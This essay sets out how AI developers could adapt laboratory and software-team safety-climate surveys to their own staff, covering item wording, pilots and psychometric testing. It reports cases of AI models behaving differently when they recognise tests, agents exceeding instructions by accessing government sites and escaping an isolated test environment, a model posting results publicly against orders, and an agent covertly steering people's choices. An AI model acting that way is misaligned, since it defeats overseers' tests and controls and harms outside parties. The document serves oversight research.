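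The Lab Climate for Research Ethics measure, whose developers surveyed 570 postdoctoral researchers, covers how a research group treats ethical conduct, not physical safety. Misconduct often harms outsiders, such as patients and other scientists who rely on false results, so the measure is a useful model for asking staff how their group treats other people. But postdoctoral researchers already know roughly what misconduct looks like, while people who set up a test of an AI model may never have considered whom it could affect. An item for them has to prompt them to think about it.

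Two items could do this:

- "Before my team gives a model access to tools or the internet, we work out who outside the company it could harm."
- "If one of our models harmed another organisation, the company would tell that organisation promptly, even if it was unlikely to find out by itself."

The item on telling victims measures what staff expect their company to do, and they may be wrong. Their answers would still be informative, because people who expect the company to keep quiet have less reason to report an incident internally. Sturdy Memorial Hospital wrote to its patients about the biopsy errors. By contrast, OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board, according to the headline of a September 2026 Fortune article that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites.

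### Good behaviour only in tests

Companies decide whether a model is safe largely by testing it, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, report that models increasingly change their behaviour when they recognise a test. They also report that standard alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

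A test can also mislead because it differs from real use, even if the model hasn't recognised it as a test. Judging by OpenAI's account, this is why its tests missed failures in its long-running model. Tests that suit short tasks may not reveal what a model does after working alone for days. OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match the conditions of use.

If an AI model learns during training to recognise tests and behaves differently in them, there may be nobody who knows and could report it in a survey. Chemists don't have this problem, because a compound reacts the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Software engineers rarely have it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests, but people at the company knew about the software, and an anonymous survey could in principle have reached them.

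It is therefore no use asking staff whether their models behave differently outside tests. They can report how their colleagues treat a good result:

- "When a model does well on a safety test, people here consider whether it recognised the test."
- "When staff notice unexpected behaviour while using our models, it leads to new or better safety tests."

OpenAI's experience supports the item on new tests. The company built evaluations from failures in internal use, and when it improved a model's results on them, the model also became safer in use. It could build these evaluations only because it had records of the failures. If staff dismiss a model's odd behaviour, test designers have no records to build evaluations from.

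The item on recognising tests is easier to satisfy without doing anything useful. A team could raise the possibility at every meeting, agree that it is worrying, and go ahead anyway. The item might still be worth including in a first survey, because a low score would mean staff take good results at face value.

### Danger before release

Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. This was its second pause in two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also says that the risks of developing and testing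 models internally grow as models become more capable.

DORA's measures would capture very little of this. A change can count as a failure only after it reaches production, so a dangerous training run doesn't affect the change fail rate. A team might get better scores by moving risk to an earlier stage, for example by giving a model wide access to internal systems so engineers can find its bugs before customers do.

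The laboratory surveys come closer, since most of their questions concern work in progress. But they assume that the experimenter is nearby and would notice if something went wrong. A training run can continue overnight on thousands of chips, and the first sign of trouble may be an automated alert. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all the training and other uses in which its models had tools.

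Safety culture affects how people apply OpenAI's new rules. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But someone still has to decide what counts as conclusive, perhaps at night, with an expensive run at stake and a history of false alarms.

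An earlier OpenAI system, for the long-running model, gave the user more discretion. The monitor could pause a session, but the user could resume it after judging the alert mistaken. This is convenient and probably fine for most alerts, but the user is also the person who most wants the task finished.

The law may put less pressure on companies before release than after it. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports disagreement about whether the summer's breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption covers the breaches, a company's own habits matter more.

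These items ask about internal work specifically:

- "If a safety alert during a training run remained unexplained, my team would pause the run, even if this delayed a release."
- "Before staff start using a new model internally, someone independent of the project has to approve the safeguards."

An item requiring the same safeguards before and after release would be a mistake. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to use models with reduced safeguards in its cybersecurity tests, because it wanted testers to see what the models could do. Such tests need stronger isolation to compensate, and an independent approver can check whether they have it.

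### Model weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and modify it, including by training away its safeguards. A company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service, but once it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it can't retrieve the copies.

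A harmless incident in 2026 showed how quickly material spreads. OpenAI had told a model to post its results from a public machine learning contest only on the company's internal chat, but the model also posted them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, which had found the entry while another organisation was evaluating the model. The material was only a better way to train a small model, but withdrawing something dangerous would not have stopped it from spreading either.

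DORA's approach to failure depends on being able to undo a change, but a developer can't take back model weights once they are published. Releasing early and fixing problems later works well for most software teams, but it is the wrong approach to publishing weights, and experienced engineers may follow it out of habit.

Laboratory accidents can also cause irreversible harm, as the explosion that injured the Texas Tech student did, but that explosion was over in an instant, while other people can keep finding new uses for published weights for years. The university surveys also concentrate on how researchers do an experiment, not on what they release afterwards.

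A careful decision to publish a model depends partly on predicting what other people could do with it. Companies' written policies are weak on this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on whether they considered how further training, or combining a model with other software, could make it more capable.

The following items would suit a company that publishes weights or is considering it:

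- "Before we publish a model's weights, we test what outsiders could do by modifying the model."
- "We require stronger evidence of safety for decisions that we can't reverse than for those we can."

A company that never publishes weights can leave out the item on modification. The item on irreversible decisions still applies, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and decisions about who may access the weights affect the chance of theft.

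### Competitive pressure on a few executives

Students can often see how the pressure to publish affects their principal investigator's decisions about safety. At an AI developer, a few executives consider what rivals are doing when they decide on a release, and most staff aren't present for those discussions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI was rewriting this document in August 2026. Executives typically have the final say at other developers too, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

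Some companies' safety rules take competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario. One argument for such rules is that holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest an excuse to lower theirs.

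Executives know about the problem. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement may be difficult. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some of their work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

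Later in September, OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Beaumont quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". This looks like good safety culture, because researchers spoke up and executives listened, at some commercial cost. However, OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure over safety. One delay also can't show how often executives overrule similar concerns. Researchers who raised concerns about earlier releases would know more about that.

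DORA's delivery measures reward speed, so they are especially poor at detecting this hazard. A team that skips an evaluation has a shorter lead time, and its change fail rate will not rise unless something visibly breaks. Items on competitive pressure need to ask about its effects on safety work:

- "In the past year, my team cut or postponed planned safety work to meet a release date."
- "When staff raise safety concerns about a release, the people who make the decision tell them what they decided and why."

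The item on cutting safety work mentions a release date instead of a competitor because staff can see a deadline but may only be guessing why executives set it. A "yes" isn't always a bad sign, since a team may sensibly postpone a test unrelated to the coming release. A short follow-up question about what the team postponed would help distinguish sensible delays from worrying ones.

Executives could take the survey too, but a group of five is too small to keep their answers anonymous. Interviews would work better, ideally conducted by someone whose job doesn't depend on the answers.

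### Promises that staff can check

Outsiders already rate AI developers' cultures, mostly by reading what the companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scores twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Eight companies scored 10% or less for risk culture, and eight did so for speak-up culture.

NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture, at 75%. Its framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and running regular safety drills. This is probably the closest that any of the twelve frameworks comes to a culture assessment. xAI mentions an employee survey, but it is about AI progress.

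Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored highest for speak-up culture, at 90%. In its framework, Anthropic promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. Staff would be able to take reports about that officer's conduct to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

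*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that the commitments in these frameworks may not reflect what companies do. Scores based on them can be too low as well as too high, since a company may score 10% because it never wrote down a practice that works well.

The whistleblowing questions in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which companies answer for themselves, have a similar limitation, but they could be useful in a staff survey. If a company tells the institute that its policy forbids a certain kind of retaliation, and half of its staff don't know or don't believe it, that difference is itself a finding. Comparing stated policy with staff answers in this way would also help a company that wants to use a survey as evidence under the EU's Code of Practice.

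An item based on Anthropic's promise about its own officer would suit any developer:

- "If my safety concern were about a senior executive, I could report it without going through that person."

This item also addresses competitive pressure, because a channel that ends with the executive who set the release date is of little use to someone who thinks the date is unsafe.

### Work that no employee did or read

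Staff surveys are based on the assumption that staff do the work, which is becoming less true at the leading AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues collected figures the companies have published about themselves. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

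People read very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, each recording one agent's session. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, so there must be between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review at most one in a million of all transcripts.

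That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most transcripts are presumably routine, just as most card payments are, and banks don't have employees read every payment. The monitors do need to flag the right transcripts, but whether they do is a technical question that can't be answered with a survey. The figure still shows how little of the work survey respondents could know about first-hand.

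Neither template's wording fits a workplace where AI agents work alongside people. "My co-workers always follow safety procedures" leaves respondents to decide whether an agent is a co-worker. DORA's "On my team, information is actively sought" might score high because agents search constantly, even if nobody reads what they find. Surveying the agents themselves might reveal little, because a model that behaves well in tests would probably also give good answers to a questionnaire.

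Staff can report on the part they still play, which is increasingly to review and approve. They may be poor reviewers. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The companies have acknowledged the problem too, writing in one of their reports that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

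People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Agents are taking over smaller ones, however. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The company is considering a rule that certain decisions need human approval, but it has not said which. Two items follow from this:

- "In the past month, I approved an AI agent's work that I did not fully understand."
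- "I know which decisions AI agents are not allowed to make here."

The item on approval asks people to admit that they approved work they didn't understand, so it depends on anonymity. Some will also say no because they don't realise that they didn't understand it. A company could check for this by planting flawed proposals among the agents' work and counting how many of them people reject. Pistillo and colleagues suggest this measure for decisions that companies reserve for people. It would also provide an outcome from outside the survey, which is rare in research on safety culture. If teams that report understanding what they approve catch no more planted flaws than other teams, the item is a poor measure of understanding.

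### What staff cannot see

People can't report a hazard that they can't perceive, however the question is worded. Suppose that, a week before the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked the staff who ran the cybersecurity tests whether the test environment was isolated. They might have answered yes, since OpenAI had put controls in place to isolate it. They would have been as sincere as the helicopter co-pilot was about the light post.

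The "don't know" option helps a little. If most people who use a new model internally don't know whether anyone approved its safeguards, that is useful for the company to learn, even if someone did approve them. But people who are confidently wrong won't choose "don't know", and their answers look the same as correct ones.

The companies' own frameworks have a similar gap. Nine of the twelve in SaferAI's review scored zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. A survey built around six known hazards doesn't fill this gap. An open question, such as "What safety problem are we not paying enough attention to?", might bring up something new if at least one respondent has noticed it.

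For everything else, a company needs evidence that doesn't depend on its employees' perceptions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends that they first assess the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

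Such evaluators could find an agent with excessive permissions even if every employee believed the permissions were fine. They would have more trouble with a model that recognises tests, because it could mislead them as easily as the staff. They might also miss things that employees are reluctant to tell a stranger, which an anonymous survey is more likely to reveal. The two methods could check each other. For example, the evaluators could count how many unexplained alerts had led to a pause in the past quarter and compare the result with how many staff said their team would pause.

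## Rewording borrowed items and testing them

Most of the borrowed items need rewording before an AI developer can use them, and rewording can change what an item measures. Keiser and Payne provide the most direct evidence of how much it changes, because they tested a nine-item safety climate scale in five kinds of university laboratory, with and without lists of local examples.

Of Keiser and Payne's 746 respondents, 219 worked in biological laboratories, 212 in animal biology, 126 in human-subjects or computer laboratories, 124 in chemistry and 65 in mechanical or electrical laboratories. Keiser and Payne compiled the lists from safety handbooks, inspection checklists, laboratory tours and interviews with people who ran the laboratories. Every respondent answered both versions, and the order did not significantly affect their scores.

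### When averages are comparable

A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. To test this, researchers compare each item's loading λ, which is how strongly the answer follows the perceived climate, and its intercept τ, which is the answer's starting point. The tests go in steps:

1. **Same structure.** The items form the same factors in every group.
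2. **Same loadings.** Each item's λ is equal across groups, so a given difference in climate moves the answer by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare how climate relates to other things, such as injuries.
3. **Same intercepts.** Each item's τ is also equal, so people who perceive the same climate give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. Only then can researchers safely compare the groups' averages.

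At each step, the researchers force more numbers in the model to be equal across groups and check how much worse it fits the data. Keiser and Payne's model had one factor and eight free loadings for each kind of laboratory. Making the loadings equal across the five kinds removes 8 × 4 = 32 free numbers. If the loadings are in fact equal, chi-square, a measure of misfit, should rise by about 32, and the chance that it rises by more than 46 is less than 5%. It rose by 28, so the general scale passed. Making the intercepts equal removed another 32 free numbers, but chi-square rose by 69, so the scale failed the third step.

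The lists of examples didn't solve the problem. With them, chi-square rose by 75 at the third step, which isn't surprising, since each kind of laboratory had a different list.

The failure doesn't show how misleading a comparison would be. *External validity of a generic safety climate scale for lone workers* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2014) tested a 12-item scale at 11 companies in trucking, electrical utilities and cable television. The intercepts differed significantly there too, but the model fitted satisfactorily with equal intercepts. A second method found only one item that worked differently between settings, and the difference had minimal effect.

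A company whose scale fails this test should therefore look at how large the differences are. If one item out of nine has an intercept 0.3 higher among engineers than among researchers, the engineers' average rises by only 0.03. If all nine do, the average rises by 0.3, which could easily be the whole gap that managers are worried about.

### What naming the hazards changed

The lists made little difference in most laboratories, but in biological ones they significantly weakened the correlation with how well people said they followed safety rules, from .61 to .52.

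In computer laboratories, the lists strengthened the correlation with injuries and raised the correlations with safety knowledge (from .41 to .63) and compliance (from .43 to .64). Correlations with the other three outcomes also strengthened, but not significantly.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to name hazards in a survey of AI developers, though the evidence is thin. Keiser and Payne found an effect in the computer and human-subjects groups combined, and then separated out the 61 people in computer laboratories. The combined group reported fewer than 20 injuries in a year, so a few people could have caused much of the change in the correlation with injuries. The result for safety knowledge is more reliable because everyone in the sample contributed to it.

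A bigger problem for AI developers is that the equipment list for this group named things such as stepladders and microwaves. People who had just read it were presumably thinking about shocks and falls, injuries they might have had themselves. The study supports naming hazards when staff are unsure what counts as one. It provides no evidence on whether people can judge how their employer handles AI hazards, which mostly threaten others.

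The study has other limits. Only 23 respondents were principal investigators, and all the outcomes were self-reported. The lists added a lot of text, which may have made people read less carefully. Nobody asked the respondents whether the lists made the items easier to understand, although that is Keiser and Payne's explanation for the result.

*Development and validation of safety climate scales for lone workers* (2013), a study of truck drivers, reports a clearer advantage for specific items. According to Keiser and Payne, the trucking items explained 6% to 11% of the variation in driving behaviour and incidents beyond what general items explained. In laboratories other than the human-subjects and computer ones, the lists added 2% or less for every outcome.

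Truck drivers already know that driving is dangerous, so unfamiliarity with the hazard can't fully explain the advantage of specific items. The trucking items also had new content, covering delivery limits and disapproval of mobile phone use. One, which Jiang and colleagues quote, was "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety." That item describes a conflict that drivers face every week, while a list of laboratory equipment only clarifies a question that people were already answering.

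Another possible reason is that specific questions tend to predict specific behaviour better, a principle that Jiang and colleagues take from research on attitudes. The trucking study used driving as its outcome, while Keiser and Payne used general questions about safety knowledge and compliance. Both explanations suggest that items about particular conflicts, such as one between a release date and an unfinished evaluation, would suit an AI developer better than general items with a list attached.

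### One item reworded

Keiser and Payne's item on equipment shows how much may have to change.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| General | Equipment in my lab is checked to make sure it is free of faults. |
| Human-subjects and computer laboratories | The same sentence, followed by a list that includes wiring, computers, stepladders and microwaves |
| AI developer (untested draft) | Someone tests the safeguards that my team relies on to make sure they still work. Examples: isolation of test environments, limits on what AI agents can access, monitors that flag unsafe behaviour, controls for halting a training run, restrictions on access to model weights. |

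"Safeguards" replaces laboratory equipment because a faulty safeguard can let a model cause harm, which is closer to the purpose of the original item. Chips and servers would be the literal counterpart of equipment, but when they break, the usual result is lost time and money. "In my lab" becomes "that my team relies on" because a central security team may run the safeguards. "Someone" leaves open who does the testing.

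The phrase "free of faults" also had to be removed. An electrician can declare a wire sound, but nobody can say that a monitor would catch every kind of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody has thought of. Staff can at least know whether anyone has tested the monitor, for example with a harmless imitation of an attack.

The draft item still has a weakness, because its list asks about several things at once. A respondent whose team tests its monitors every week but has never tested its isolation has no right answer to give and may settle for a 3. The laboratory lists had the same weakness, but an unchecked sandbox is a more serious problem than an unchecked microwave. A company that is especially worried about isolation should ask about it in a separate factual question: "In the past three months, has anyone tested whether our test environments can reach the internet?"

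### Is this a minor change?

DORA advises changing the Westrum items only slightly. Some changes are clearly slight. Keiser and Payne replaced "supervisor" with "principal investigator (PI)/laboratory manager" even in their general items, and regarded this as common practice. Asking about safeguards instead of equipment changes the subject of the question, so DORA would probably not consider it a slight change.

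Their results suggest that DORA's caution is justified. In chemical laboratories, scores with and without the lists correlated at .86, so adding examples did little to change who scored high or low. In human-subjects and computer laboratories, the correlation was only .66, even though the nine sentences were identical and the same people answered both versions.

Keiser and Payne nevertheless concluded that the two versions were equivalent in that group. But when they made the intercepts equal, chi-square rose by 16.3, above the usual cut-off of 15.5 for eight degrees of freedom. By the standard they applied elsewhere, the two versions were not equivalent. Adding examples had changed the measurement in the same group where it improved the correlations.

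A designer who rewords an item to fit a new hazard can no longer rely on the original's track record. The Westrum items are worth keeping intact because their value lies largely in past use. Rewording a laboratory item loses much less, because the evidence for the original came from people thinking about burns and broken glass, but the reworded item needs testing as though it were new.

### Expert review

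*The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) describes unusually thorough testing of the scale that Keiser and Payne shortened. The team started with 1,504 items from 62 existing measures and cut them to 133 by judgement alone.

They removed items about the respondent instead of the group ("I regularly contribute to our safety efforts"), items about the nature of the work ("My job is hazardous"), near-duplicates, and items that combined two claims. Some of the borrowed and newly drafted items for AI developers break these rules. DORA's "Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded" combines two claims, since a company may encourage collaboration but reward only individual results. A designer should also split the draft item on whether decision-makers tell staff "what they decided and why".

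The draft item "I approved an AI agent's work that I did not fully understand" is about the respondent, so it can be a separate question, but its answers shouldn't be averaged into a score for the team's climate.

Beus and colleagues later asked 11 experienced safety researchers to sort the 30 items that remained into seven topics. The researchers chose the intended topic 83% of the time. Most disagreements were about items that could also fit under leaders' commitment to safety. An AI developer could do the same exercise in an afternoon with ten people who did not help write the survey. If half of them put an item about incident reporting under "competitive pressure", the item needs rewriting.

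Experts are less good at noticing that an item is hard to understand. A security engineer knows what "isolation of test environments" means and may not realise that a colleague in another department doesn't.

### Interviews about meaning

The remedy is to have staff answer an item and explain what they took it to mean. Keiser and Payne describe a model by Tourangeau and colleagues in which answering has four parts: understanding the item, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing an answer. An interviewer can ask about each part. For the draft item on safeguards, the questions might be:

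- What did you think of when you read "safeguards"?
- Which particular test or safeguard did you have in mind?
- How did you decide between a 3 and a 4?
- Would anything make people here reluctant to answer this honestly?

People can interpret even simple words differently. Keiser and Payne cite research by Belson, who found that people apply different age limits to the word "children". "Tests" could be just as ambiguous at an AI developer, where many people test models all day and may not realise that the item is about testing safeguards.

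Interviews can reveal problems that survey scores miss. *When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a cybersecurity culture survey piloted in two countries at DNV, a Norwegian risk management company, and on interviews with 30 employees. Incident reporting was among the highest-scoring topics in both countries. In the interviews, however, most people saw phishing as the main risk and were unsure how to handle other incidents. They may have answered the survey sincerely with phishing emails in mind.

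An AI developer could easily get the same false reassurance from an item on reporting safety concerns if staff take "safety concerns" to mean only offensive chatbot replies. Interviews can reveal this misreading early, but they aren't anonymous, so the interviewer should come from outside the management line and ask how respondents understand the question, not whether their team behaves well.

A small number of interviews can be enough. *A mixed methods approach to examining safety climate among truck drivers* combined 7,246 survey responses with 18 interviews to identify the company practices drivers had in mind when they answered key items.

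### A pilot

A pilot tests the procedure as well as the questions. In DNV's pilot, 30% of invited staff responded in one country and 67% in the other. Staff in the country with the lower rate had a policy against links in emails, and some people mistook the invitation for phishing. For the later worldwide survey, DNV invited its own employees through an internal platform they already knew.

AI developers also have security-conscious staff, who may not open an unexpected link from an outside survey firm. But employees may doubt that a survey on the company's own system is anonymous. A pilot can use both routes to compare response rates and answers to sensitive items.

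It can also show which items nearly everyone agrees with, and which draw so many "don't know" answers that they would leave gaps in any scale that included them.

Careless answers are another problem. Beus and colleagues had 1,505 people complete their 133 items online, mixed with five absurd statements such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property." They kept only people who disagreed with enough of these statements, which excluded 63% of the sample. Those respondents were answering a very long questionnaire for a gift card, so employees answering a short survey about their own workplace would probably be more careful. Including one or two check items in the pilot would test this.

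### Factor analysis and invariance

Factor analysis tests whether the answers group together as the designer expected. Beus and colleagues randomly split their remaining 562 respondents, using 333 to choose the items with the highest loadings and the other 229 to confirm the result. This guards against choosing items that did well by chance. The final 30 items covered seven topics, which were related closely enough to support an overall score.

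Choosing items by their loadings can remove ones that matter for AI safety. An item on access to model weights may have a low loading because few people work with weights, or because the company protects weights well and handles everything else badly. Dropping it would make the scale more consistent, but the survey would no longer cover access to weights. The company can instead leave the item out of the average and report it separately.

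Invariance testing comes last because it needs a settled set of items and the most data. The obvious groups to compare at an AI developer are researchers, product engineers, security staff and people in non-technical jobs. If the intercepts differ between these groups, the company shouldn't rank them. It can still track each group over time, provided the group keeps interpreting the items the same way.

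### The cost of cutting too far

Companies want short surveys, but they can make them too short. After its pilot, DNV cut the cybersecurity questionnaire from 62 items to 35 and sent it to 21,148 people worldwide, of whom 6,502 answered. *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (Bach and Kaiser, 2026) reports alphas for nine topics, ranging from .23 for social media use to .67 for knowledge of the company's policies, all below the usual minimum of .7.

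Bach and Kaiser attribute the low alphas to the limit on length, which was there to protect time that staff could charge to clients. That is only part of the explanation. If k items have similar variances and an average correlation r, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The three social media items had an alpha of .23, so their average correlation was about .09. Nine items correlated this weakly would have an alpha of only .47, and it would take about 24 to reach .7. The items had too little in common for averaging them to make much sense.

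Huang, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *An Item-Response Theory Approach to Safety Climate Measurement*, got much better results with scales almost as short. They used answers from 29,179 workers at 46 companies to find which items best distinguished people who perceived a good climate from those who perceived a poor one. They then cut two 16-item scales to four items each. The short scales had alphas of at least .89 and correlated at least .95 with the originals. Those correlations are somewhat inflated because the same answers counted towards both the short and the long scores, but the short scales were clearly usable.

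DNV's project team chose its items differently, by asking subject experts and the company's management which ones were redundant or less relevant. This is a reasonable way to judge relevance, but only data can show which items belong together. Consulting management also gives it a say in which questions are cut, which would be a bad idea for a survey about whether executives put release dates before safety.

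Borrowing from validated questionnaires didn't guarantee higher reliability either. Seven of the survey's nine topics came from published questionnaires. The company's researchers wrote the items for the other two, policies and leadership, and those two had the highest alphas.

Low reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller relative to the spread of answers, because random error adds to that spread. With an alpha of .23, a real difference between two groups would appear at roughly half its size. Bach and Kaiser found the culture "broadly consistent across the organisation", with mostly small differences between groups. That may be true, but unreliable scales would tend to produce the same result even if the groups differed more.

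An AI developer with room for only 15 questions would do better to measure one or two topics with four or five questions each and use the rest as separate factual questions. It should not spread the 15 questions over seven topics and report a score for each.

### What a company of a few thousand people can test

An AI developer with 3,000 employees would get about 900 responses at DNV's worldwide response rate of 31%, and nearly 1,900 at the 62% average for the companies in Huang and colleagues' study. Either number is enough for factor analysis with a random split, which Beus and colleagues did with 562.

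The company could also test the wording by randomly giving half its respondents the general version of a scale and the other half the version that names AI hazards. If scores varied as much as they did in Keiser and Payne's study, 450 people in each half would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. When new safeguards make the list of examples out of date, the company could randomly assign the old and new versions for a year to measure how much of any change in the score came from the new wording.

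Invariance tests are feasible for a few large groups, such as research and engineering, but not for individual teams of ten. Small groups can also pass these tests too easily. In Keiser and Payne's study, the general and expanded versions passed every test of equivalence among the 65 people in mechanical and electrical laboratories but failed among the 219 in biological ones. The smaller group may have treated the two versions alike, or it may have been too small to reveal a difference.

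Testing the survey against later incidents is harder still. Beus and colleagues ran this test at a petrochemical company with 64 workgroups, which recorded 432 relevant safety events in the six months after the survey. The correlation between a group's climate score and its later events was −.18, and −.25 for injuries alone. A study would need about 240 groups for a good chance of detecting a correlation of −.18. A company of 3,000 people might have 300 teams, but many would return too few responses to be included.

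An AI developer could test whether its survey predicts common events, such as unexplained alerts or agents that exceed their permissions, if it logs them by team. A careful team would record more of these events if it monitored its models better, so the analysis would have to account for how closely each team watches its models. Serious incidents are too rare for one company to run the same test on them, however good the survey items are.

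## Scoring the survey and reading the results

Once an AI developer has tested its questions and collected the answers, it will usually want to average the answers and show management the result. The company in the example below and all its figures are invented. Its 400 respondents answered the six Westrum items on DORA's seven-point scale.

| Group | Respondents | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 150 | 6.0 |
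| Product | 180 | 6.1 |
| Evaluation and safety | 40 | 3.9 |
| Infrastructure | 30 | 5.5 |
| Whole company | 400 | 5.80 |

The evaluation and safety group, which tests models for dangerous abilities and is closest to the hazard, averages slightly below the neutral answer of 4, even though the overall mean of 5.80 looks generative.

The 40 evaluation and safety staff make up only a tenth of the respondents, so their score barely affects the company mean. If they had scored 6.0 instead of 3.9, the company mean would have been 6.01. If they had all given the lowest possible answer to every item, it would still have been 5.51. A rise of less than half a point among product staff would offset the effect of evaluation and safety scoring 3.9 rather than 6.0.

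### Why the average suits DORA better

A company average is reasonable for DORA's purpose because many teams contribute to software delivery and their results roughly add up. If most teams share information well and one doesn't, most releases go smoothly, and the rest arrive late or need a rollback.

One ignored warning may be enough to cause a serious AI accident. If evaluators have stopped reporting that a model recognises its tests, product engineers' openness about bugs doesn't make up for it. The average also weights each group by headcount, which has little to do with the danger the group deals with. Weighting the four groups equally would give a mean of 5.38, which still looks fairly good. The company could weight them by hazard, but it would have to guess the weights, and reporting all four means is simpler.

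The low score needs checking too, because evaluators look for faults all day and may mark harshly. Groups can use the same scale differently, as the invariance tests on laboratory staff showed. Still, marking habits would have to differ greatly to produce a two-point gap. Evaluators have also probably had to deliver bad news about a model more often than product staff, so their answers are more likely to come from experience.

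### Whether a group shares a view

An average of 3.9 could come from 40 lukewarm people or from two camps that disagree. Researchers distinguish these cases with an agreement index, which compares how much people's answers vary with how much they would vary if everyone answered at random:

agreement = 1 − observed variance / variance expected from random answers

*An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) gives the random variance for an item with A answer options as (A² − 1)/12, assuming every option is equally likely. With seven options, the random variance is 48/12 = 4.

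Suppose the evaluation and safety group also averages 3.9 on the item about messengers not being punished. If the variance is 1.0, agreement is 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75. In that case, most people chose 3, 4 or 5, so the group broadly shares a neutral view. If the variance is 3.2, agreement is only 0.20, and few people may have chosen an answer near the average.

In the invented company the variance is 3.2 because the group contains two teams of 20 that answered differently. The safety researchers average 5.4 on the item and the evaluators 2.4. The variance within each team is about 0.95, so agreement within each is about 0.76. The evaluators largely agree that people who bring bad news get punished, which is a much more specific finding than "evaluation and safety is neutral".

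If the variance is above 4, the index is negative. Researchers sometimes reset negative values to zero, but O'Neill notes that this discards useful information, because a negative value can mean that people's answers cluster near opposite ends of the scale.

A group can show good overall agreement and still be split. *Perceptual equivalence of psychological climates within groups* (Beus and colleagues, 2012) recommends checking whether people on either side of a dividing line, such as rank, mean the same thing when they describe the group's climate. An AI developer could compare managers with staff, or long-standing employees with those who joined through an acquisition.

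Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for averaging a group's answers. O'Neill traces this cut-off to little more than a phone call in the 1980s, and it is especially unhelpful for long scales. The most common index for a whole scale is

agreement for k items = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

where r is the agreement calculated from the average variance of the items. If r is 0.20, a six-item scale gets 0.60 and a ten-item scale gets 0.71, although people disagree just as much in both cases. When Beus and colleagues tested their 30-item scale at a petrochemical company, the median agreement within workgroups was .99. That sounds like near-unanimity, but it corresponds to about 0.77 for a single item.

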